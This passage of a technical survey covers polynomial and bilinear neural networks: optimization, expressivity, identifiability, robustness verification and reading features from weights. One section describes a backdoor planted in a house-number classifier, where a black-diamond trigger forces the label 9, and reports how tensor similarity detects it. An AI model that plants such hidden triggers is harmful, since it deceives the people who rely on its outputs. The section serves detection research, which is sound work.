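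Training could escape, because at $w = 0$ the value of $a$ has no effect on the error. It could move $a$ to −1 and then increase $w$ to 1. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (2018) proves that, for squared error, networks with $d$ inputs, one output and at least $2d+1$ squaring units always have a path like this to the best weights, along which the loss never rises. But gradient descent may not follow that path, as the example shows.

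Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, avoid the problem by fixing every output weight at 1 and training only the hidden weights. They prove that if there are at least as many hidden units as inputs, every local minimum is global, and every saddle point has a direction in which the loss curves downwards. The theorem covers any dataset and any smooth convex loss, with or without weight decay. Earlier results then imply that gradient descent from a random start reaches a global minimum.

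The proof uses the fact that, with equal output weights, $M = W^\top W$, so rotating the rows of $W$ into one another leaves $M$ unchanged. If the weight vectors don't span the whole input space, some rotation produces a unit whose weights are all zero. Moving that unit's weights slightly in any direction $b$ adds a small multiple of $(b\cdot x)^2$ to the output. At a local minimum no such addition lowers the loss, and together with the zero gradient this is exactly the condition for $M$ to be the best matrix the network can produce. If the weight vectors do span the input space, a zero gradient for $W$ forces a zero gradient for $M$, so $M$ solves the convex problem.

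A sum of squares is never negative, so this network can't represent $x_1x_2$. *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (2017) had already proved a similar theorem for squared error with fixed output weights of both signs, but that theorem requires about twice as many units.

Du and Lee's second theorem allows fewer units than inputs, as long as $k(k+1)/2$ exceeds the number of training examples. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, 346 units are enough, whereas the first theorem requires 784. The second theorem holds only if a small random term is added to the loss. Du and Lee also show why the extra units need not cause overfitting. Weight decay penalizes the sum of all squared weights, which here equals the sum of the eigenvalues of $M$, so it favours matrices of low rank. If the size of the weights is limited, their bound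 on the generalization gap depends on the number of examples but not on the number of units.

*Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks* (Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann, 2020) proves that bad local minima exist in quadratic networks, but that training can escape them easily if there are at least as many units as inputs and the model can use the length of each input vector as an additional predictor. The paper extends this result to deep quadratic networks with more units than necessary.

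### Adding one unit at a time

Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, observe that if a network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, its hidden outputs are usually linearly independent. The hidden weights can then stay at random values, and training reduces to a convex problem in the output weights. Such a network would overfit badly, as they point out, so this mostly shows that extra units make optimization easier.

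Their practical result is an algorithm with a guarantee, which avoids gradient descent on the hidden weights altogether. It begins with the best affine function and then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the matrix $\frac1n\sum_i \ell_i'\,x_ix_i^\top$, where $\ell_i'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for example $i$.
2. Add a squaring unit whose weights are the leading eigenvector of this matrix, the direction in which a new square changes the loss fastest.
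3. Refit all the output weights, which is a convex problem.

To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best network with $k$ squaring units (with weight vectors of length one and output weights between −1 and 1), the algorithm needs more than $2\beta k^2/\varepsilon$ units, where $\beta$ limits the curvature of the loss. For $k = 10$, $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it needs over 2,000 units. This requirement is probably higher than necessary. In detecting pedestrians in small image patches, the algorithm with 40 units reached a slightly lower test error than gradient descent on a network of the same size, and took much less time.

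### Counting the functions an architecture can produce

These theorems need wide layers, partly because a narrow layer can reach only some of the polynomials of its degree. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019) measure how many polynomials a network can reach when it raises every hidden sum to the power $r$. As the weights vary, the coefficients of the polynomials the network computes form a set in the space of all possible coefficients. The *dimension* of this set is the number of independent directions in which a typical function in it can change while staying in the set.

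A network with two inputs, two squaring units and three outputs has 4 + 6 = 10 weights. Doubling a unit's input weights and dividing its output weights by four doesn't change the output, so each unit has one redundant parameter, which leaves 8. The three outputs are quadratic forms in two variables, with 9 coefficients in total, so the set of functions the network can compute has one dimension fewer than the full space.

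The three outputs are all linear combinations of the same two squares, so they must be linearly dependent, and the network can't produce $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ together. Kileel and colleagues express this dependence by setting the determinant of the 3 × 3 matrix of coefficients to zero.

The equation is necessary but not sufficient. The outputs $x_1x_2$, $x_1^2-x_2^2$ and 0 satisfy it, but no pair of squaring units computes them. The two squares would have to be linear combinations of $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2-x_2^2$. In every such combination the coefficients on $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ add up to zero, but in the square of a nonzero weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ they add up to a positive number. The bilinear layer in the first section computed the same two functions with two units. Dimension doesn't account for outputs that satisfy the equation but that squaring units can't compute, so it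 somewhat overstates expressivity.

Subtracting the rescalings can also give the wrong answer. With three inputs, two squaring units and one output, the count is 8 − 2 = 6, but the true dimension is 5. Sums of squares have a further redundancy, because

$$a^2+b^2 = \Big(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2,$$

and any other rotation of $a$ and $b$ works too. If the units cube their sums instead, this freedom disappears and the dimension is 6.

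For one hidden layer and one output, the Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem of 1995 lists every case in which the count fails. Massarenti and Mella (2025), in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*, reproduce the list. It contains the quadratic networks with at least two units but fewer units than inputs, and four isolated cases:

| Degree | Inputs | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
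| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 14 |

The first of these explains why a random cubic in five variables needs eight cubing units, even though seven units have as many free parameters as the cubic has coefficients. *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (2024) mentions a shallow network whose designers used the theorem to choose its width.

### When the set fills the whole space

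An architecture is *filling* if its dimension equals the number of coefficients. Kileel and colleagues searched for the smallest filling architectures by computing dimensions at random weights. For two inputs, one output and eight layers of squaring units, the output is a polynomial of degree 256 with 257 coefficients. One of the smallest filling networks has hidden widths of 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 8, 8 and 4, with 322 weights. In all their examples the widths rise and then fall, and they conjecture that this always holds.

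A filling network may still miss some polynomials, as in the determinant example, but doubling every hidden width lets it produce all of them. This is because a filling network can produce every polynomial in some small ball, and any polynomial is a weighted sum of two from that ball.

Kileel and colleagues prove that if a sufficiently deep network with $d$ inputs has a hidden layer of $2d-2$ units, it cannot fill the space, however wide its other layers are. For images of 784 pixels, this width is 1,566 units.

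Dimension matters for training because a set of lower dimension than the space around it can't be convex, and some convex loss has arbitrarily bad local minima on such a set. Kileel and colleagues prove only that such a loss exists, not that squared error on real data behaves this way. Practical image networks are very far from filling. Massarenti and Mella consider that an advantage for noisy data, since a network that can produce every polynomial is more likely to fit the noise.

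### When the function determines the weights

To interpret a network's weights, one needs to know whether quite different weights could give the same function. Reordering the hidden units never changes the function, and neither does rescaling them if the next layer's weights are adjusted to compensate. A network is *identifiable* if these are the only changes to its weights that leave the function unchanged.

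The single output $x_1^2+x_2^2$ is not enough to identify two squaring units, because of the rotations above, but adding a second output, $x_1^2-x_2^2$, is. Each hidden square must then be a linear combination of the two outputs, and therefore of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. Such a combination is a perfect square only if it contains just one of these terms, so one hidden unit must square a multiple of $x_1$ and the other a multiple of $x_2$.

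Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, extended this kind of result to deep networks of pure powers. With one hidden layer, the question is whether a CP decomposition is unique, and theorems about tensors answer it. A layer with $d_0$ inputs, $d_1$ units and $d_2$ outputs is identifiable for almost all weights if its degree is at least

$$\frac{2d_1-\min(d_1,d_2)}{\min(d_0,d_1)-1}.$$

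If all three widths are 10, this is 10/9, so squaring is enough. With 20 hidden units it is 30/9, and the condition requires degree four. Standard algorithms can then recover the weights from the coefficients in reasonable time. The condition is sufficient but not the best possible.

They prove, as their main theorem, that if every pair of successive layers in a deep network is identifiable, even when its inputs are limited to the narrowest width so far, then only finitely many essentially different sets of weights give the same function as the whole network. This covers all networks whose widths never increase from layer to layer, with degrees of at least two (or three in the last hidden layer if there is only one output). It also covers arbitrary widths of two or more if each layer's degree is at least $2d-1$, where $d$ is the layer's width. Earlier bounds on the degree grew with the square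 of the width.

"Finitely many" can be more than one. Usevich and colleagues give an example with the outputs $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2$ and $(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2$. One network has first-layer units that read $x_1$ and $x_2$. Another has units that read $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, from which it forms $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$, and it gets the second output from

$$(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2 = (x_1^2+x_2^2)^2 - (2x_1x_2)^2.$$

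The two networks compute the same function, but an analyst would read different features from them. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that such cases are exceptional. Massarenti and Mella proved this, in a revision of September 2026, for networks with two or more outputs whose degrees reach $2d-1$. *The Geometry of Polynomial Group Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, apart from rescaling, typical functions again come from finitely many sets of weights in networks that share weights according to a symmetry, as the units of Giles and Maxwell did.

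Residual connections make it much easier to identify a network's weights from the function it computes. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, study layers of constant width that compute $x + \varphi(Wx+b)$ with a polynomial activation function $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is a typical polynomial of degree five or more, the function determines almost every choice of weights uniquely, without even the freedom to reorder or rescale neurons. If $\varphi$ is a pure power and there are no biases, degree two is enough, and only signs remain undetermined. For a network of width 10 without residual connections, the theorem of Massarenti and Mella needs degree 19.

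The residual connection fixes the order and scale of the units because it adds each unit's output to one particular coordinate. It also helps with the proof. Suppose two networks with cubing units have the same output but different sums $p$ and $q$ in one unit of the last layer, and that these sums have degree $R$. The difference of their cubes is

$$p^3-q^3 = (p-q)(p^2+pq+q^2),$$

which has degree at least $2R$. The residual path carries terms of degree at most $R$, so it can't compensate, and $p$ must equal $q$. The proof then removes the last layer and repeats the argument on the one before it.

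Most residual networks don't have this exact form. A quadratic block $x + W(Ux\odot Vx)$ has an output matrix, so reordering its hidden units still doesn't change the function. All these theorems also assume exact knowledge of the function, so they don't establish how accurately an analyst could recover weights from a finite number of noisy outputs.

### Certifying a classifier

Known coefficients can also help prove that a classifier is *robust*, meaning that small changes to an image never change the label it receives. Let $g$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If every pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$, the allowed images form a box, and none of them receives the rival label if $g$ is positive everywhere in the box.

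The test that needs the least computation tracks the range of every intermediate value through the network. An example is $g(z) = 0.1 + z - z^2$, where $z$ is one pixel with a value between 0 and 1. The term $z$ is at least 0 and $-z^2$ is at least −1, so the test gives a lower bound of −0.9. The true minimum is 0.1. The bound is loose because the test lets $z$ be 0 in one term and 1 in the other.

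Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, get better bounds from the second derivatives. For a box with sides from $l_i$ to $u_i$, they replace $g$ with

$$g(z) + \alpha\sum_i(z_i-l_i)(z_i-u_i).$$

The added term is never positive inside the box, so the new function never exceeds $g$. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the new function is also convex, and gradient descent finds its minimum. In the example, $\alpha = 1$ cancels the curvature of $g$ and leaves the constant 0.1, which is the exact minimum of $g$ over the box.

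In general, each pixel adds at most $\alpha(u_i-l_i)^2/4$ to the gap between the lower bound and the true minimum, so halving a side of the box divides that side's maximum contribution by four. The algorithm therefore splits the box into smaller ones until every lower bound is positive or it finds an image that the network mislabels. Given enough time, it always reaches the correct answer.

On networks of degree two with 16 hidden units, this was much faster than Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, with pixel changes of up to 1/255 of the full range, it averaged 1 second instead of 250, and both certified 277 of the 460 correctly classified images. The following table shows results for convolutional networks. The last column is the share of images for which a search found no change that fools the network, so the certified share can't exceed it.

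| Images | Degree | Accuracy | Allowed change | Certified | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 98.6% | 0.026 | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 63.5% | 1/255 | 44.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 62.6% | 1/255 | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 62.6% | 2/255 | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| STL-10 | 4 | 38.1% | 1/255 | 21.7% | 21.9% |

The simple range test certified no images on these networks. The better method is nearly exact for the smallest changes but far from exact at 2/255. Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't scale to high degrees. The networks in the table are also far less accurate on photographs than the deep polynomial networks described earlier, some of which have degree 256 or more.

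*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) calculates the exact distance from an image to the nearest point where the label changes. That point satisfies a system of polynomial equations. The method starts from a similar system with known solutions, gradually deforms it into the system to be solved, and follows every solution along the way. The real solution closest to the image gives the distance.

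The cost depends on how many solutions there are, including complex ones. A general boundary of degree $D$ in $n$ inputs has

$$D\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(D-1)^i$$

of them. With 784 inputs, this is 1,568 for degree two but about $3\times10^{236}$ for degree three. Particular architectures can do better, and Alexandr and colleagues found fewer solutions than for general cubics in small attention layers without the usual exponential. Still, exact distances for image-sized inputs look out of reach beyond degree two.

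### Hard cases

For a box, even degree two is hard in the worst case. Suppose someone wants to divide whole numbers $c_1,\dots,c_n$ into two groups with equal sums, a classic NP-hard problem. Consider

$$\Big(\sum_i c_ix_i\Big)^2 + \sum_i\big(1-x_i^2\big)$$

with every $x_i$ between −1 and 1. Neither part can be negative. The total is zero only if every $x_i$ is 1 or −1 and the signed sum vanishes, which is exactly an equal division. One hidden layer of $n+1$ squaring units and a constant computes this polynomial, so a fast method that could certify every such network would also solve the division problem. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete as well, so polynomials offer no escape in the worst case.

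Learning also becomes hard as degree and depth grow. In the greedy algorithm of Livni and colleagues, adding a product of three sums requires finding the best rank-one approximation of a third-order tensor. This is hard in general, whereas the matrix version is an eigenvector calculation. They use an approximate solution instead, which makes the number of units in their guarantee also grow with the number of inputs.

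Livni and colleagues note that an algorithm can learn a polynomial network of any fixed depth in polynomial time by fitting every coefficient of the polynomial the network computes. That is little help in practice, since a polynomial of degree eight in 784 inputs has about $3.7\times10^{18}$ coefficients. They also show that, under an assumption from complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn these networks if the depth may grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs. This is because such networks can approximate networks of sigmoidal units, which are already hard to learn.

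The theorems for pure powers don't transfer easily to gated layers either. A bilinear unit is the difference of two squares, by the identity in the first section, so a bilinear layer is a squaring network whose units come in pairs with opposite output weights. Identifiability holds for almost all weights, but it fails for these paired weights, because doubling a bilinear unit's gate weights and halving its value weights changes both squares but not their difference.

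SwiGLU is not a polynomial, so no finite list of coefficients describes it, and its functions have no finite-dimensional space to fill. *CP-MLPs* applies its theorems to each degree of SwiGLU's Taylor series separately and gets widths that are necessary but generally not sufficient. The series for SiLU also converges only when the gate's sum is between about −3.14 and 3.14. Trained models can easily exceed that range, and outside it the coefficients no longer give the layer's output.

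## Reading a bilinear layer from its weights

A list of coefficients describes a bilinear layer completely but explains little. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts, want a much shorter description that a person can follow.

### What activations leave out

Most current methods start from activations. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as "this word is a negation", that a network represents as a direction in its activations. To find features, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. Pearce and colleagues point out that this method shows which features are present but not how the weights produce them.

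Activation functions make the second question hard. Suppose three features are each absent (0) or present (1), and a ReLU unit computes $\max(0, a_1+a_2-a_3)$. Features 1 and 2 together give 2. Feature 3 alone gives 0, and adding it to either of the others lowers the output from 1 to 0. Someone who had tested only single features and pairs would expect all three together to give 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, but the unit gives 1. In general, the effect of one feature depends on all the others.

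Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argued that bilinear layers avoid this problem. If the input is a sum of features $d_i$ with strengths $a_i$, a bilinear unit computes

$$(u\cdot x)(v\cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} a_ia_j\,(u\cdot d_i)(v\cdot d_j).$$

Each term involves either two features or one feature paired with itself. With 50 active features there are 1,275 such terms, and their effects add up.

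The same expansion extends an earlier account of transformers to include bilinear feed-forward layers. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues wrote small transformers as sums of paths from the input tokens to the output, but only for models without feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a typical model's weights. In a one-layer transformer, the feed-forward layer receives the sum of the token's own vector and one contribution from each attention head. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of this sum, so its output splits into products of the token with itself, the token with a head, and two heads. With 12 heads there are 13 × 13 = 169 products, each with a coefficient tensor that an analyst can compute from the weights.

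Sharkey's expansion leaves out normalization and treats the attention weights as fixed, although they depend on the text through an exponential. The note contains no experiments, and Sharkey says its ideas about how layers construct features are speculative.

### From an output direction to eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues, a group that includes Sharkey, turned the argument into a method. For a bilinear layer $W(Ux\odot Vx)$, it has four steps:

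1. Choose an output direction $c$, such as the weights that a classifier uses to score the digit 5.
2. Form the *interaction matrix* $Q = \sum_r (c\cdot w_r)\,u_rv_r^\top$, where $w_r$ is column $r$ of $W$, and $u_r$ and $v_r$ are row $r$ of $U$ and $V$.
3. Average $Q$ with its transpose, which leaves the function unchanged.
4. Compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $e_i$ of the result.

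The layer's output in the chosen direction is then exactly

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern, and $e_i\cdot x$ measures how well the input matches it. Squaring removes the sign, so an input that matches the pattern's negative counts just as much. A match raises the output if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative.

The product $x_1x_2$ has eigenvalue $\tfrac12$ along (1, 1) and $-\tfrac12$ along (1, −1). These directions split it into the two squared terms from the first section, $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. At (2, 3) the terms are 6.25 and −0.25, which add to 6. At (2, 0) they are 1 and −1, which cancel. The unit therefore responds only when both inputs are active, even though each squared term responds to either input alone.

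An analyst can ignore eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, since keeping those with the largest eigenvalues in magnitude gives the closest matrix of a given rank. The output on real data may still be less accurate than it could be at that rank, because an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue may align strongly with common inputs.

If no output direction is available, the analyst can flatten the two input indices of the coefficient tensor into one and apply a singular value decomposition to find the directions with the strongest interactions. In a digit classifier, the most important direction separated 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, from digits with a prominent horizontal line, especially 5.

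### Strokes, edges and stray pixels

Pearce and colleagues first studied small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For the digit 5 in MNIST, the top two positive eigenvectors match the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom segment. One negative eigenvector matches an upward curve in the top right, which is evidence against a 5. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors mostly match edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

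Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percent. The top eigenvectors were also similar across networks trained from different random starts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 depending on network size.

The patterns also exposed overfitting. In networks trained without regularization, some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images largely removed these pixels and produced patterns that looked more like pen strokes. Shifting, rotating or blurring the images did not remove them, and neither did dropout, which switches off random units during training. Weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvalues but hardly changed the patterns. (The paper is inconsistent about whether noise also reduces that number. The main text reports that it does, while the measurements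 in the appendix show an increase.)

To test whether the eigenvectors affect the network's decisions, Pearce and colleagues used them to build *adversarial masks*, fixed patterns that cause errors when added to an image. Adding an eigenvector by itself works poorly because it may overlap with eigenvectors for other digits. For example, (1, 0) overlaps with (0.6, 0.8). The mask (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second, so it activates only the first. Masks built this way lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and pushed predictions towards the intended digit. Building them required no training and no runs of the network. On a network trained without noise, a mask could work even when confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1 percent of images.

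Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task with a known answer, taken from a 2023 challenge by Stephen Casper. In the challenge, a network labels an image "true" if it resembles a hidden target image, or the target with black and white reversed. They trained a bilinear network on this task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target. The method recovered the rule without using any data. But this task suits it unusually well, because a squared match is the same for a pattern and its negative. The method also can't analyse the challenge's original network, which isn't bilinear.

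### A negation circuit in a language model

In a deep model, the outputs of a middle layer have no class labels. Pearce and colleagues therefore used features from sparse autoencoders as output directions. They studied a six-layer transformer with 33 million weights, trained on simple children's stories.

One output feature in layer 4 is active on words such as "not" and "never", and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. Its interaction matrix shows that input features that promote negative words interact strongly with features for negation, while neither kind has much effect by itself. The layer thus reverses the expected sentiment only when a negation is present.

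The feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the pair for $x_1x_2$. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel. When a negation is also present, the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue dominates. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, so it accounts for a little under half of the variance. The correlation is 0.76 when the feature is active.

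Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested many features in this model and in two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million weights. When a feature was active, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features.

This result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In the largest model, training an autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, but reduced the reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. A low correlation may therefore be due to a poorly trained autoencoder instead of a complicated layer, and the usual measures of autoencoder quality barely detect poor training.

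### What it costs to use bilinear layers

Shazeer's bilinear layer did slightly worse than SwiGLU, and Pearce and colleagues found the same in models trained on children's stories. After equal numbers of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear layer, 1.332 for ReGLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU reached the bilinear layer's final loss with 6 percent less training. With equal training time, the difference almost vanished (1.337 against 1.336) because the bilinear layer ran faster. A more efficient implementation of SwiGLU could restore the gap.

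Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four models of about 500 million weights each to the same loss. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers needed about the same amount of data. Also replacing attention with a polynomial version increased the data needed by about 4 percent and the number of weights by about 10 percent. Polynomial variants did much worse in smaller models, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for standard attention at that size. Given these uncertainties, Riggs estimates that polynomial attention is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better than standard attention.

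Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model to bilinear layers: TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights and uses SwiGLU. They wrote its gate function as $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$, where $\beta = 1$ gives SiLU and $\beta = 0$ gives $z/2$, which makes the layer bilinear. They lowered $\beta$ gradually from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens and then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than the original model's after the same extra training (about 5 percent higher perplexity), and the gap was still shrinking.

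This is little training compared with the 3 trillion tokens of TinyLlama's original run, so conversion looks practical. However, the converted model may compute some things differently from the original, so reading its weights explains the original only indirectly.

### Agents that look for cheese

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They took a simplified version of IMPALA, a standard agent, and replaced its ReLU layers with bilinear ones. The bilinear agent matched or beat the original in four simple video games.

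One game puts a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. Oozeer and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations, to detect cheese at one particular position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. They used the probe's main component as the output direction for an earlier bilinear layer. Because that layer is convolutional, its eigenvectors are small image filters. The top positive filter responded most strongly to the cheese but also to other patterns, and the top negative filter cancelled many of those other responses. The probe's main component accounted for only 30 percent of its variance, and reaching 90 percent took 16 components.

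They then removed eigenvectors to see whether the agent still worked. With only one eigenvector kept for each action, the agent solved nearly all the mazes, which is good evidence that the top eigenvectors matter. In the convolutional layers, keeping two filters for each channel fully preserved performance, but this was guaranteed because each channel is one product of two weighted sums. Its symmetric matrix therefore has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping two removes nothing.

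### Several layers at once

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that if an analyst traces each eigenvector of a later layer back through a stack of bilinear layers, the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, treat the whole stack as one tree tensor network, which they call a χ-net. Their algorithm first rewrites the layers, without changing the function, so that all but the last preserve lengths and angles. It then measures how much each hidden direction contributes to the coefficient tensor of the entire network and drops those that contribute least. This resembles rounding a tensor train.

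On photographs of house numbers, the algorithm removed about 70 percent of the hidden dimensions of a three-layer network without reducing its accuracy. At one junction, analyzing a single layer separately gave about 166 effective dimensions, while analyzing the whole network gave 3.3.

In the first two layers, products with the appended constant 1 accounted for about 90 percent of the size of the interaction matrices. These products are linear, so the first two layers mostly added up image patterns, and the last layer did most of the multiplying. The last layer's eigenvectors could therefore be traced back to the image, where they looked like digits.

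The paper's abstract describes the accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks, but its own table shows a small gap:

| Hidden layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A linear model scores only 23 percent on the same images, so the networks' accuracy depends on the products they compute. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret because their many layers may interact in complex ways.

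### Comparing whole models

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use coefficient tensors to compare models. Their *tensor similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two models' symmetrized tensors. For example, a 2×2 matrix with a 1 in the top right and 0s elsewhere computes $x_1x_2$, and so does one with its single 1 in the bottom left. The cosine between these matrices is 0, but symmetrizing makes them identical, so their tensor similarity is 1. Tensor similarity is 1 exactly when one model's function is a positive multiple of the other's. It can be calculated layer by layer, without building the full tensors, which would be far too large.

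The method can detect a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that changes a model's output when a trigger is present. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues continued training a house-number classifier after adding a small black diamond to 10 percent of the images and labelling those images as 9. The model then classified 96 percent of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on normal test images stayed at 81 percent. They used each similarity measure to compare saved versions of the model from before and after the backdoor was added. The table gives the average similarity within these two groups minus the average similarity between them, so a higher number means clearer detection.

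| What the measure compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Full coefficient tensors | 0.24 |
| Coefficients for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The last measure is the clearest, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity uses no images, but it needs a trusted earlier version of the model for comparison. The experiments give stronger evidence that something changed than of which parts of the model caused the change.

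The researchers prefer the version that weights inputs as if they were random Gaussian vectors. This covers inputs that a test set would miss, but it also counts differences on inputs that may never occur.

They extended the comparison to attention by replacing the usual exponential with a product of two linear attention patterns. Each pattern multiplies two token vectors, and the product of the patterns multiplies a fifth, so the layer has degree five. In a two-layer transformer of this kind, tensor similarity showed distinct stages throughout training, while the other measures separated only the earliest versions of the model from the rest.

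### Features that are not perpendicular

The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, but a network's features need not be. Suppose a layer computes $(a\cdot x)^2+(b\cdot x)^2$ with $a$ = (1, 0) and $b$ = (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvectors point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, so neither matches $a$ or $b$.

A better algorithm can't fix this for a single output, because the same sum of squares can come from many different sets of directions. The negation circuit is also ambiguous in this way. Its eigenvectors mix sentiment with negation, and Pearce and colleagues could separate the two only because an autoencoder had already identified them. They suggest learning a sparse dictionary from the coefficient tensor, which would not force the directions to be perpendicular. Using several outputs together should also help, because the identifiability theorems for polynomial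 networks show that additional outputs can remove the ambiguity.

A related approach learns quadratic features from activations. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose features are quadratic forms $x^\top W_ix$, built from directions that need not be perpendicular. They applied the autoencoders to Qwen 3.5, an ordinary language model with 0.8 billion weights. One feature was positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative on other uses of "for". Features that combined several directions reconstructed the activations better than single-direction features, so a single direction often misses part of the structure.

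The individual features were not very stable, as only 15 to 50 percent of them agreed between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity. The spaces the features covered together agreed by more than 90 percent when the sparsity settings were similar. Dooms and colleagues conclude that it may be more useful to ask which decomposition is easiest to interpret than which is true. Their autoencoders also work on models that aren't bilinear, but they start from activations again, so they don't explain how the model's weights produce the features. The researchers have not yet tested whether changing a feature changes the model's behaviour as expected.

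### Normalization and ordinary models

The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer without biases still apply when its input is normalized, because dividing the input by $r$ divides the output by $r^2$ but leaves its direction unchanged. Normalization complicates the analysis when a residual connection adds this output to the original signal, because $r$ depends on the input and changes their relative sizes. Riggs argues that a common form of normalization can be expressed as a tensor network, but concedes that the normalization inside the attention layers of the trained models cannot.

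The main practical limitation is that most deployed models use SwiGLU and standard attention. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues consider polynomial models useful as test beds even if nobody deploys them at scale. Riggs suggests building smaller, specialized models for tasks where reliability matters more than general ability. Both proposals are reasonable, but neither explains the models people use now. TensorLens writes an entire standard transformer as one tensor. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), that tensor depends on the input, so unlike a bilinear layer's coefficients, it can't describe the model for all inputs at once.

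### How nonlinear ordinary feed-forward layers are

An ordinary layer would be easier to read if it were nearly linear. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) tested how close to linear the feed-forward layers are in six language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, which use standard GELU layers without gates. Balogh replaced one layer at a time with the affine function that best fit its inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then measured the rise in perplexity.

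| Model | Weights | Smallest rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (without first layer) | 345M | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162M | 8.6% | 118% |
| Pythia-410M | 405M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 1.9% | 513% |

Many middle layers are thus easy to replace, but some, often early ones, are essential. The results for the three smaller Pythia models are less certain because Balogh tested only some of their layers.

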